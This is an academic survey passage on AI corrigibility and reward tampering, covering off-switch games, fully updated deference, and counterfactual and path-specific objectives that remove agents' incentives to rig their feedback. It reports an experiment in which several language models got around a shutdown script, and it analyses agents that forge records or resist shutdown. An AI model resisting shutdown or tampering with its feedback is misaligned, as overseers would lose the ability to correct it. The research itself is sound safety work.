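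A fixed error rate is crude, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person whose probability of allowing the action, π(U_a), rises smoothly with its value. If the machine's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U_a)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The subtracted term is what the machine would lose if somebody overruled it equally often but at random. The other term is larger when the machine is more uncertain and when the person responds more sharply to the action's value.

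A machine that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies does less for the person, so more uncertainty isn't always better. In the simulations, the loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from. Deferring to the person can also be wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

### How often may the person be wrong?

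The figure of 3/7 is high because the machine in that example was very unsure. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) considers a more confident one, an AI assistant called Rob that may book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. Deferring to an infallible Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Here G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so Rob stops deferring once Alice's signal is wrong more than 0.5/41 of the time, or about 1.2 per cent. A bad phone line could cause that many errors, and so could Alice lying or being mistaken about what she wants. If Rob were surer still, even rarer errors would be enough to stop him deferring.

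Rob would always accept free information, since he could ignore it. Deferring removes that option, because he must carry out whatever Alice decides. If her error rate is 2 per cent, hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob books the hotel whatever she says, while deferring is worth 39.68. Similarly, the farm robot could read the slip and still plant whatever it chose, but pressing the off switch both provides evidence and stops the machine. When the person never errs, being able to ignore the evidence adds no value.

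One reply is that Rob is right not to defer if Alice is more likely to be mistaken than he is. Neth accepts this when Rob's prior is reasonable. But designers were supposed to make the agent uncertain about its goal so that they wouldn't have to specify people's preferences exactly, and a good prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Another reply is that such cases may be rare. Neth answers that misleading signals are common and that a single failure may be irreversible. His example, borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

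Neth also doubts that a machine would always value learning. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a machine could reasonably assign some probability to doing it incorrectly. This objection is strongest when the machine is already confident. A small chance of incorrect updating could cancel Rob's gain of 0.5, but is much less likely to cancel the gain of 3 in the earlier example.

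### Why nobody can read the error rate off the data

Every figure so far depends on a likelihood, meaning the probability of each record given each possible goal. On the farm it is the 90 per cent. One might hope that the robot could learn it from a long run of past slips. Suppose 34 per cent of them had "wheat" on them. At least three explanations fit:

| Chance that the owner wants wheat | How often the slip is right | Share of slips with "wheat" | Best response to the slip |
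|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 90% | 0.34 | Plant the word on it |
| 0.34 | 100% | 0.34 | Plant the word on it |
| 0.70 | 10% | 0.34 | Plant the other crop |

More slips wouldn't help, because neither Θ nor the score that depends on it ever appears in the data. The designer therefore has to supply the likelihood, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Showing the robot its score each autumn wouldn't solve the problem either, because a displayed score is another record with its own reliability.

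Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning supplies the likelihood by assuming that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. This assumption rules out the owner who nearly always writes the wrong word. But it doesn't describe data the machine has tampered with, because a forged slip isn't a person's rational attempt to get the right crop.

Better data can make the agent less dependent on any one source. A plain reward signal gives information only about the situation the agent is in, so the agent can't distinguish a good situation from a bad one with a corrupted signal. Decoupled feedback gives information about other situations, whether past, future or hypothetical. For example, the owner might remark at the market, far from the robot, that a dry spring calls for barley. Everitt and Hutter explain that the agent can then check data from different situations against one another,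 and that it can learn the true utility function from rich enough decoupled data even if some of the data are corrupt.

For example, if the owner writes three slips on different days and each is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. That figure requires the errors to be independent, which they won't be if one mistaken belief affected all three slips. Decoupling is not always enough either. Everitt and Hutter mention an environment, built for an earlier paper, in which a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning agent still corrupts its data.

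### When the machine's model is wrong

An off switch is most useful when something else has failed. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines machines whose uncertainty about the goal is implemented in a faulty program.

In his main example, Θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 to the person if Θ = 0 and −50 if Θ = 1, while a safe action is worth 1. In one machine in ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty machine assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54, both higher than the safe action's 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person advises. Five per cent of the time, the machine is faulty and Θ is 1, which lowers the person's average by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add.

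Giving the person a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the machine decides whether to follow it. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty machine expects 2 or 54 if it keeps running. The instruction may give it information about Θ, but no value of Θ would make shutting down the better choice. If the designers hard-code obedience to that one instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any machine that refuses. A working machine then gets 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. The danger returns if the faulty machine can bypass the point where the instruction takes effect.

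Errors in the prior or in how the machine classifies actions cause similar trouble. Carey describes a machine that represents two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It observes the person choosing the good one every time and predicts each choice perfectly, but always takes the bad one itself. Testing its predictions of people's choices wouldn't reveal the fault. If the good action were shutting down, the machine would permanently ignore shutdown instructions.

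None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine's beliefs about U_a are correct. Carey objects that a last resort shouldn't depend on every other part being right. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it, and thinks such a system could feasibly be described within the cooperative framework. Both approaches need some part of the machine to work, but a short piece of code is much easier to check than a prior over everything people might want.

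### A machine with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. Clark concludes that deference depends both on how well calibrated the machine is and on where else the information is available.

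Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. A machine thinks one of three utility functions is correct and starts acting on the first. It sees its programmers approach the shutdown button and infers that the correct function must be the second or the third, with equal probability. Suppose the machine's best compromise between the two would score 5, people left to themselves would score 7, and the machine would score 10 if it knew which function was correct. If it has to choose now, it prefers shutdown, since 7 is more than 5. But it may also be able to avoid shutdown, watch people to find out which function is correct, and then act on it. That plan scores 10 minus whatever the machine loses by learning, so the machine prefers it whenever the loss is less than 3. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

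Arbital argues that designers would defeat the purpose of the uncertainty if they made it impossible to resolve. The machine defers to people because it believes that what they do depends on the correct utility function, so it can learn the function by watching them. If what people do gives no information about the function, the machine has no reason to defer to them. It then averages over the remaining uncertainty and behaves as though it had one fixed utility function, like the farm robot that couldn't read the slip and planted wheat.

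A defender of the approach can answer that a machine is no threat if it has correctly learned what people want and acts on it. Arbital also says that designers could let the machine run if its prior were sure to lead to the right values. The objection applies to a machine whose prior leads to the wrong values. Once it has all the evidence it can get, it is as hard to correct as one that started with the wrong utility function, and it has the same reason to resist changes to the prior. This problem and Carey's both arise because uncertainty about the goal makes a machine correctable only for mistakes that its own model includes.

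An Arbital page from about 2017 suggests looking for a machine that could believe its reasoning about the goal would be wrong even after it considered all the evidence, including evidence of its own unreliability. Nobody had found a way to formalise that belief at the time.

The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that machines will resist, either. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the main arguments for expecting resistance need further assumptions, for instance about how much a machine values human welfare relative to its other goals. He also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. A machine with this kind of preference could comply without judging whether the person's request was good evidence about Θ.

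Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved maths problems and learned partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of them, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that this was one study of one harmless task, and that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in a follow-up on three models. The experiment doesn't test the off-switch theorem. Neth observes that nothing in the design of such models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so they may have no prior over Θ for the theorem to apply to.

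## What should the agent do if the record counts as it would have been without it?

Under the counterfactual objective, the score depends on the word the owner would have written if the robot had followed the default policy a0. Unlike the hidden-goal objective, this objective doesn't require the designer to specify how reliable the slip is.

Each of the three envelope instructions from Armstrong and colleagues has a counterpart on the farm:

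| The function that counts | On the farm | Path from the plan to the word that counts | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody wrote an hour ago | The old slip in the drawer | None | Uninfluenceable |
| What the envelope will contain in an hour | The noon slip, R_a | A → R | Riggable |
| What it would have contained without the agent | The noon slip under the default, R_{a0} | None | Uninfluenceable |

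The default policy is a constant, so no arrow runs from A to R_{a0}. The robot can still forge the slip on the desk, but this changes R_a, which doesn't enter the score.

Suppose the default is to leave the slip alone. The robot's plans are then worth:

| Plan | Ordinary objective | Counterfactual objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plant wheat at once | 3 | 3 |
| Plant barley at once | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Wait, then plant what the slip names | 5.3 | 5.3 |
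| Forge "wheat", plant wheat | 9 | 2 |
| Forge "barley", plant barley | 3 | 1.8 |

Forging "wheat" is worth 3 − 1 = 2, because the wheat has value only on the days when the owner would have written "wheat" anyway. Even without the penalty of 1, forging would be worth 3, which is less than the 5.3 from waiting.

### Averaging over what the default would have produced

Armstrong and colleagues show that the same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Take a process ρ, which may be riggable, and a default policy a0. In a given environment μ, the default policy leads to each complete history h with some probability, and ρ assigns probabilities to utility functions after each history. Averaging over the histories gives

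η_{a0}(u | μ) = Σ_h P(h | a0, μ) ρ(u | h)

The agent doesn't know μ, so it averages again, this time over its beliefs after the history h that it has actually seen:

ρ_{a0}(u | h) = Σ_μ η_{a0}(u | μ) P(μ | h)

This equation has exactly the form that defines an uninfluenceable process, with η_{a0} as the rule that assigns utility functions to environments. The agent's own plan affects only h, and h matters only as evidence about μ. On the farm, μ is just the value of E_R, so the default leads to one definite slip in each environment. (If μ left part of the owner's choice to chance, the sum would average over that part, so the result depends on how the modeller describes the noise.)

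In the career example, suppose the child would ask the mother by default, and all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. If the child instead asks the father and hears "banker", the original process gives banker a probability of one. The new process rules out only the environments in which the father would say "doctor". Because the parents' answers are independent, the mother is still equally likely to say either, and each career keeps a probability of one half. If the parents tended to agree, the father's answer would be evidence about the mother's.

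The construction also removes the robot's incentive to spin a wheel and copy the result onto the slip. That process was unriggable, but the robot still preferred spinning, worth 5.8, to waiting, worth 5.3. When the owner's own word counts, planting according to the wheel's result is worth only 0.09 × 10 + 0.49 × 4 = 2.86, so the robot waits.

### Why the robot still wants information

A twin network shows the objective in one diagram, with the field taken from the actual day and the word used to score it from the default day.

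```
   actual day         shared noise       default day

        A                                    a0
       / \                                   |
      v   v                                  v
      S<--R <------------ E_R ------------>  R*
      |                                      |
      v                                      |
      U <------------------------------------+
```

R* is the slip under the default, R_{a0}. A waiting robot reads the actual slip before it plants, so the slip can affect the score by changing what the robot does. This path, through S, is the only one from the actual slip to U. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only reason such an agent can have to influence the actual record is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Their conclusion requires the same kind of assumptions as for the hidden-goal objective, including that the record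 has no direct effect on the outcome.

Some of the resulting behaviour is welcome. If a tractor's noise would distract the owner and change the word they write, the robot has a reason to keep the engine off until noon, because it gains from reading what the owner would have written undisturbed. But the robot would also gain by pressing the owner for an early answer at breakfast, as it would under the hidden-goal objective.

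Sometimes the agent doesn't need the actual record. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues use a default policy of walking to the user and staying there. An agent that has already learned how the user makes corrections can predict that, under this policy, the user would have set the weights to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

### The robot that hands out wristbands

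Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot at a concert venue. Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and the robot guesses correctly from their looks two times in three. At the door it can give a person a wristband, refuse one, or check the person's ID. Checking the ID reduces its reward by 1. If it doesn't check, a staff member does so one time in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward. Later the robot serves at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

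The robot would do either job well if it were rewarded for that job alone. At the door, it would give wristbands to the people who look old enough, and at the bar, it would serve the people with wristbands. If it is rewarded for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband. This earns 0.99 per person, because the robot loses only when staff happen to check a teenager, while sorting people by their looks earns 149/300, or about 0.50. The wristband is a record because it determines whether serving a drink is worth +1 or −1, and the robot can write this record.

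Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the actual wristband with the one the person would have had if the robot always checked ID. Under that default, adults get wristbands and teenagers don't. The reward for serving therefore depends on the person's age, which the robot's actions at the door can't change. Serving someone who looks old enough is worth about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

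The robot never carries out the check that defines its reward. For someone who looks old enough, checking ID would bring the total reward to −1/3, compared with 1/3 for giving a wristband on sight. The default would be a very bad way to run the venue, with an average reward of −1 in the model, but it only has to produce a reliable record. The repair also doesn't improve the robot's judgement of faces. A third of the people who look old enough are teenagers, and the robot will serve nearly all of them.

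Armstrong and O'Rourke point out another drawback of the repair: the actual wristband no longer controls the robot. For people who want that control, they suggest a different method. The robot gains or loses at the bar only if staff have checked the customer's ID, with +1 for serving an adult and −1 for serving a teenager. Staff choose whom to check at random, so the robot can't affect how often they check. At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know whether a check took place, but it can reason about both possibilities. If staff have checked the customer, a wristband means the customer is an adult and no wristband means a teenager, so the robot can only gain by serving someone with a wristband and only lose by serving someone without one. It therefore follows the wristband in front of it and has no reason to hand out extra ones.

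### What happens in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual construction in the small simulated world where an agent can ask either parent about its career. The money is one square north of the start, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1.

The agents used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. Armstrong and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each setting. The counterfactual agent's default was to walk to the mother, so her answer was the one that counted for that agent, whether or not the agent went to hear it.

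| What the agent believes the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both agents already know that the mother will say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The ordinary agent walks to the mother first and then comes back for the money, which takes five steps instead of one, because its utility function changes only if its history includes her saying it.

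When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoids asking them, because the answer would give it a utility function under which the best available prize is worth 1. Without an answer, it values the money at half of 10, so it takes the money and credits itself with 4.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the trip. But under the utility function either parent would have given it, the money is worth nothing, so its total is −0.1.

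When all four combinations are equally likely, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer. He disagrees with the mother half the time, and in those cases the agent collects the wrong object.

These comparisons depend on Armstrong and colleagues' choice to treat the counterfactual process as the correct one, which makes the mother the authority. If they had chosen the father, then with all four combinations equally likely, the ordinary agent's 5.2 would have been its true score, and the agent that asks the mother would have averaged only 2.25. The case where both parents would say "doctor" is stronger evidence, because the ordinary agent does badly whichever parent is right. All the figures can be calculated from the layout of the grid. The training runs also show that a simple learner finds the bad policies without being told about them.

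### Forecasts that nobody reads

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. If people act on its forecasts, it can earn a reward for accuracy by choosing an answer that makes itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to score it only when nobody reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, a device hides the answer, and an automatic system later scores the forecast against what happened. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people see its answer.

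*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the effect with a coin toss. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always 0, so no arrow enters the reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so no arrow runs from the answer to the world. Neither case therefore has a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design as a twin network, in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

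Suppose the question is about a number F, the answer is o, and the reward for a hidden answer is −(F − o)². The best answer is then the average of F on the occasions when the answer stays hidden:

o = E[F | nobody reads the answer]

Since nobody reads o on those occasions, o can't affect F.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When a forecast stayed hidden, the company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. When it was public, the company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company with a fixed profit of 6 and a public forecast of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts could have announced 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

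Whether the lower figure is the more useful one depends on why someone asked. An investor may want to know what the company will actually earn. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about coming dangers wants to know what will happen if nobody reacts, and hopes that people will react and make the warning false.

One large advantage of hiding real answers, compared with the slip on the farm, is that the hypothetical world sometimes happens, so the oracle can learn from it. But the automatic system has to be able to score the hidden answers. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even though the oracle's advice stayed hidden. People also must not put the same question to another oracle after a hidden answer, because the original oracle would then be forecasting a world in which they had read the other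 one's reply. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are hidden only inside the model that the oracle plans with. This avoids wasting real answers, but the forecast can no longer be checked against what happens when an answer is really hidden.

### Leaving some causal routes out of the calculation

A record is only one of the things a designer may want to protect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* generalises the method to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. The designer chooses which causal routes may count. The agent then maximises its utility with every delicate variable Z set to the value it would have had under a default action:

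E[U_{a, Z_{a0}}]

On the farm, with the slip as the delicate variable, a path-specific objective usually gives the same scores as the counterfactual objective. The scores differ when the slip affects the outcome directly, as it does when the seed merchant pays the farm 5 whenever the slip has "wheat" on it. Under the counterfactual objective, the robot's best plan is to read the slip, plant what the owner asked for, and then change any "barley" to "wheat" to get the merchant's payment. This averages 5.3 − 0.7 + 5 = 9.6, against 5.3 + 1.5 = 6.8 for leaving the slip alone. A path-specific objective calculates the merchant's payment from the default slip as well, so altering the slip only reduces the score by 0.7, and the robot leaves it alone.

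In the paper's example, an agent is hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing is useless and it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the agent takes the short way, because it responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

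An agent can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. In the paper's simulated news service, users grew more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift in preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but they didn't stop it. Preferences drifted somewhat even when the system chose topics at random. The method therefore makes an agent safe only if whatever is delicate, such as users' preferences, can withstand behaviour that isn't aimed at changing it. The paper calls this property stability, but gives no way to prove that something has it.

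A training method called *MONA* (2025) removes the paths that run through later time steps by rewarding each action for its immediate result and by a separate approval score. The paper uses the path test for instrumental control incentives to prove that such an agent can have a control incentive on the state its action produces and on the rewards for that step, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can have a control incentive on all of them.

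### What the designer has to get right

The construction makes a process uninfluenceable whatever the default policy is, so being uninfluenceable doesn't show that the default was a good choice. If the farm robot's default were to forge "wheat", R_{a0} would be "wheat" every day, and neither the robot nor the owner could influence the robot's utility function. If the concert robot's default were to give everyone a wristband, it would serve nearly everyone.

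"Do nothing" is not always a safe choice either. Suppose wheat takes more work than barley, so an owner whose robot stands idle would write "barley". The robot would then plant barley, even though the owner wants wheat because a working robot is there to plant it. A default of waiting by the field, ready to start, would give a better record. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* describes cruder options for a designer who can't simulate a whole default policy, such as using a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes, or its present value.

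The agent may also ignore people when they are right. For example, the owner might walk past at eleven, see the robot's wheels sinking into wet soil, realise that wheat will rot there, and write "barley". Had the robot stayed idle, the owner would have seen no wheel tracks and would have written "wheat". So the robot reads "barley", works out that its tracks prompted the instruction, and plants wheat. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest letting the user replace the whole learning process, in an agent with no incentive to prevent this. The user could then fall back on the instruction currently in force.

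This problem grows as the agent becomes more useful. An agent that does little leaves the actual world close to the default one, and most corrections would have happened in both. After ten years of robot farming, the agent has to work out what the owner would have written on a farm that never had a robot, with different debts, different soil and perhaps a different owner. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* limits this problem by restarting the hypothetical from the present state at each decision. The drawback is that the agent accepts whatever has already happened, including its own accidents. For example, it uses the path that it cleared by mistake.

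Everitt and colleagues see this objective as having an advantage over the hidden-goal objective. If the owner's way of choosing a word is stable and works the same way in both worlds, the agent can learn it from experience, and the designer needn't specify how reliable each record is. However, their sample algorithm starts from a prior over the intended utility function, which it uses as the common cause of the actual and hypothetical corrections. If the robot on the farm waits until noon, it has followed the default, so R_a equals R_{a0} and it gets its answer directly. Once its actions have changed what the owner writes, it has to estimate the word the owner would otherwise have written, and no slip will ever show that word.

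## Can experiments show what the record would have said?

Under the counterfactual objective, the robot's own plan produces the field, and the word the owner would have written under the default policy scores it. As a sum over words r and outcomes s, the objective is

E[u_{R_{a0}}(S_a)] = Σ_{r,s} P(R_{a0} = r, S_a = s) u_r(s)

Each probability in the sum covers both the word the owner would write if the robot followed the default and the outcome on the same day if it followed plan a instead. Experiments measure the two separately. If the robot follows the default on a thousand mornings, it learns how often the owner writes "wheat". If it follows plan a on a thousand other mornings, it learns what plan a does to the field. No morning is in both groups, so the robot never sees which words go with which outcomes.

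Suppose the robot can ask the owner at breakfast, without penalty, and plant whichever crop the owner names. The owner answers "wheat" on 30 per cent of days, just as often as an owner left alone writes "wheat" at noon. This match doesn't show that the breakfast answer is what the owner would have written at noon, because the frequencies would be the same if the two were unrelated.

| Breakfast answer and undisturbed noon word | Both wheat | Both barley | Worth of asking |
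|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0.30 | 0.70 | 5.8 |
| Unrelated | 0.09 | 0.49 | 2.86 |
| Opposed as often as the frequencies allow | 0 | 0.40 | 1.6 |

Waiting for the slip is worth 5.3, so asking is the better plan only if the owner's answer at breakfast would match the slip they would have written unasked on more than about 93 per cent of days. The owner could still write a slip at noon after answering, but it might be different because they had been asked. These frequencies alone don't distinguish the owner's answers from spins of the wheel that stops at "wheat" three times in ten.

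### When separate experiments are enough

If R_{a0} and S_a are independent, the probability of each pair is the product of two probabilities that experiments can measure. For example, a robot that forges "wheat" and plants wheat always gets the same field, so the plan is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 whatever else is true of the owner. If one batch of seed in five is bad, and seed quality is independent of the owner's mood, the plan is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 1.4.

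An observation can destroy this independence. Suppose the owner grumbles in the evening if they wanted barley or if the seed was bad. After a grumble, the probability that the owner would have written "wheat" is 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08, and the probability that the seed is good is 0.56/0.76, or about 0.74. Multiplying them gives a 6 per cent chance that the field is both wanted and healthy. The true chance is zero, because the owner would not have grumbled if it were both. So the product rule requires that the record under the default is independent of the outcome under the plan, and that the robot has observed nothing that bears on both.

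Experiments are also enough if the plan leaves each day's record exactly as the default would have left it. Then R_a = R_{a0}, and the robot sees the relevant word and the outcome on the same day. But the robot needs to learn that the records match from something other than the experiments. An experiment can show that a plan leaves the frequency of "wheat" unchanged, but the breakfast question also leaves it unchanged.

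### The chess player that would rather lose

The chess player mentioned earlier, which reverses its goal because losing is easier than winning, shows how much can depend on the pairing. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, a coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads, it plays white with utility function u_white, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black with u_black = 1 − u_white. Before the toss, the agent may choose to "invert", which swaps the utility function but not the side.

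The process is unriggable, since each function has probability 1/2 whether or not the agent inverts. Suppose the agent wins half its games when it tries and can always lose on purpose. If it doesn't invert, it scores 0.5 on average. If it inverts, it plays one side and gets credit when the other side wins, so it loses on purpose and scores 1.

The comparison below is a new derivation from Armstrong and colleagues' set-up, as they don't apply the counterfactual objective to this game. The default is "do not invert", and the comparison uses two models of the coin. In the same-coin model, the coin lands the same way whatever the agent does. In the flipped-coin model, inverting also turns the coin over. The table lists what happens when the agent inverts.

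| Model | Coin if left alone | Coin after inverting | Side played | Function after inverting | Function under the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same coin | heads | heads | white | u_black | u_white |
| Same coin | tails | tails | black | u_white | u_black |
| Flipped coin | heads | tails | black | u_white | u_white |
| Flipped coin | tails | heads | white | u_black | u_black |

The two models have identical interventional probabilities. In both, an agent that inverts plays white with u_black or black with u_white, each half the time. An agent that doesn't invert plays white with u_white or black with u_black, each half the time. Nobody could tell the models apart, however many games they played, because each game has only one toss, and the agent either inverts or doesn't.

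In the same-coin model, the function that counts always favours the side the agent is playing. The agent has to try to win, so inverting is worth 0.5, the same as not inverting, and the counterfactual objective removes the incentive to invert. In the flipped-coin model, the function that counts favours the opponent, so the agent loses on purpose and scores 1. The incentive is then as strong as before.

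The original learning process is also uninfluenceable in the flipped-coin model. The function is u_white whenever the coin would have landed heads if left alone, whether or not the agent inverts, so η can assign u_white to that environment and u_black to the other. Inverting changes the agent's seat but not its goal, so the agent has to lose to reach the goal. In the same-coin model no such η exists, because it would have to assign u_white to heads if the agent does not invert and u_black to heads if it does.

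More generally, let q be the probability that the coin would land differently if the agent inverted. After inverting, losing on purpose is worth q and trying to win is worth 0.5. Results from games played one at a time are compatible with any q from 0 to 1, so the plan "invert, then lose on purpose" could be worth anything in that range under the counterfactual objective.

### Remodelling an unriggable process

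The flipped-coin model is an instance of a general result, the partial converse mentioned earlier. Armstrong and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that, for any unriggable process, one can replace the environments and the rule for choosing utility functions so that the new process is uninfluenceable, each action leads to each observation with the same probability as before, and every complete history leads to the same expected utility function as before. An agent's expected utility depends on the process only through the expected utility function, so the best plan and its value don't change either, and the chess player still inverts.

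The new environments can always be the deterministic ones, each of which fixes in advance what the agent would observe after every possible sequence of actions. When there is only one action, the proof's recipe for the new rule is

η′(μ) = ū_0 + Σ_a [ū(a, o_a) − ū_0]

where ū_0 is the expected function at the start, o_a is what environment μ would show after action a, and ū(a, o_a) is the function that this history leads to. The recipe adds up the changes that all the possible actions would cause, including those the agent doesn't take.

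For the child whose parents' answers are independent, ū_0 is ½u_B + ½u_D. If both parents would say "banker", each answer adds ½u_B − ½u_D, so η′ assigns that environment the function (3/2)u_B − ½u_D. If the parents would disagree, their contributions cancel and η′ assigns ½u_B + ½u_D. When the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the two functions is u_B, as it should be.

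The algebra works, but (3/2)u_B − ½u_D is a strange thing to discover about the world, because the process could never have given the child a function that penalizes success as a doctor. The solution isn't unique. Armstrong and colleagues give another that assigns 2u_B when both parents say "banker", 2u_D when both say "doctor", and the zero function when they disagree. For the chess game, the recipe treats the coin toss after inverting as independent of the toss that would have happened without inverting. The flipped-coin model gives the same expected functions using only u_white and u_black.

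In another version of the parents' example, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask, and afterwards the child sees both. The child's history now reveals the whole environment, so the four original environments can't be enough. If the mother has written "banker" and the father "doctor", η′ would have to assign both u_B and u_D to the same environment. The theorem still holds, but only with twelve extra environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. All sixteen environments are equally likely, and these impossible changes cancel in the probabilities of what the child sees.

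Anyone who knows that writing on paper doesn't change by itself can reject those twelve environments. In the remaining four the process is influenceable, so the theorem doesn't make an unriggable process safe. The theorem shows that the difference between "unriggable" and "uninfluenceable" can lie entirely in assumptions about what would have happened otherwise, and the agent's experience cannot test those assumptions.

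### Environments that only several agents could tell apart

*Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) defines two kinds of equivalence between environments. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment with hidden states that change in response to actions and produce the agent's observations. Two environments are equivalent if a single agent could never tell which one it was in. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents, all facing the same chance events, still couldn't tell after comparing their actions and observations.

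Two chess players might see the same result of a fair coin toss (the same-coin model), see opposite results of one toss (the flipped-coin model), or each see an independent toss. The probability that both see heads is 1/2 in the first model, 0 in the second and 1/4 in the third. All three models are equivalent, but no two are counterfactually equivalent. Real agents can never compare what they see in this way, because only one of them can act at a given moment of a given game.

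The note *Counterfactuals on POMDP* gives a formula for the probability that history h′ would have happened, when h actually happened and the two separate at time t:

P(h′ | h happened) = Σ_s P(s_t = s | h) P(h′ | h_t, s_t = s)

Here h_t is the part the two histories share, and s_t is the hidden state when they separate. The steps are the same as for the failed wheat crop, with the hidden state in place of the noise. The formula is correct if the hidden state includes everything the two continuations have in common, which is the earlier independence condition applied to sequential decisions.

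In the note's example, an agent can either wait for one of two results or randomise, and it randomises and gets result 1. The probability that waiting would have led to result 0 is 0.5 if there is only one starting state and chance acts afterwards. It is 0 if there are two starting states and each fixes the same result for both actions. A single agent would see the same frequencies in both environments. *Uninfluenceable agents* uses the same two actions, with waiting as a way to get a person's answer. A process that also accepts the randomised result is influenceable in the environment with one starting state but uninfluenceable in the environment with two, because there randomising would reveal the answer the person was going to give.

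Armstrong proves that every environment is counterfactually equivalent, over any finite number of turns, to a deterministic one in which only the initial state is uncertain. The new initial state lists the random outcome for every combination of state, action and turn. Armstrong draws these outcomes independently. A modeller who writes "heads with probability 1/2 after either action" in the ordinary POMDP format has therefore chosen independent tosses, perhaps without noticing.

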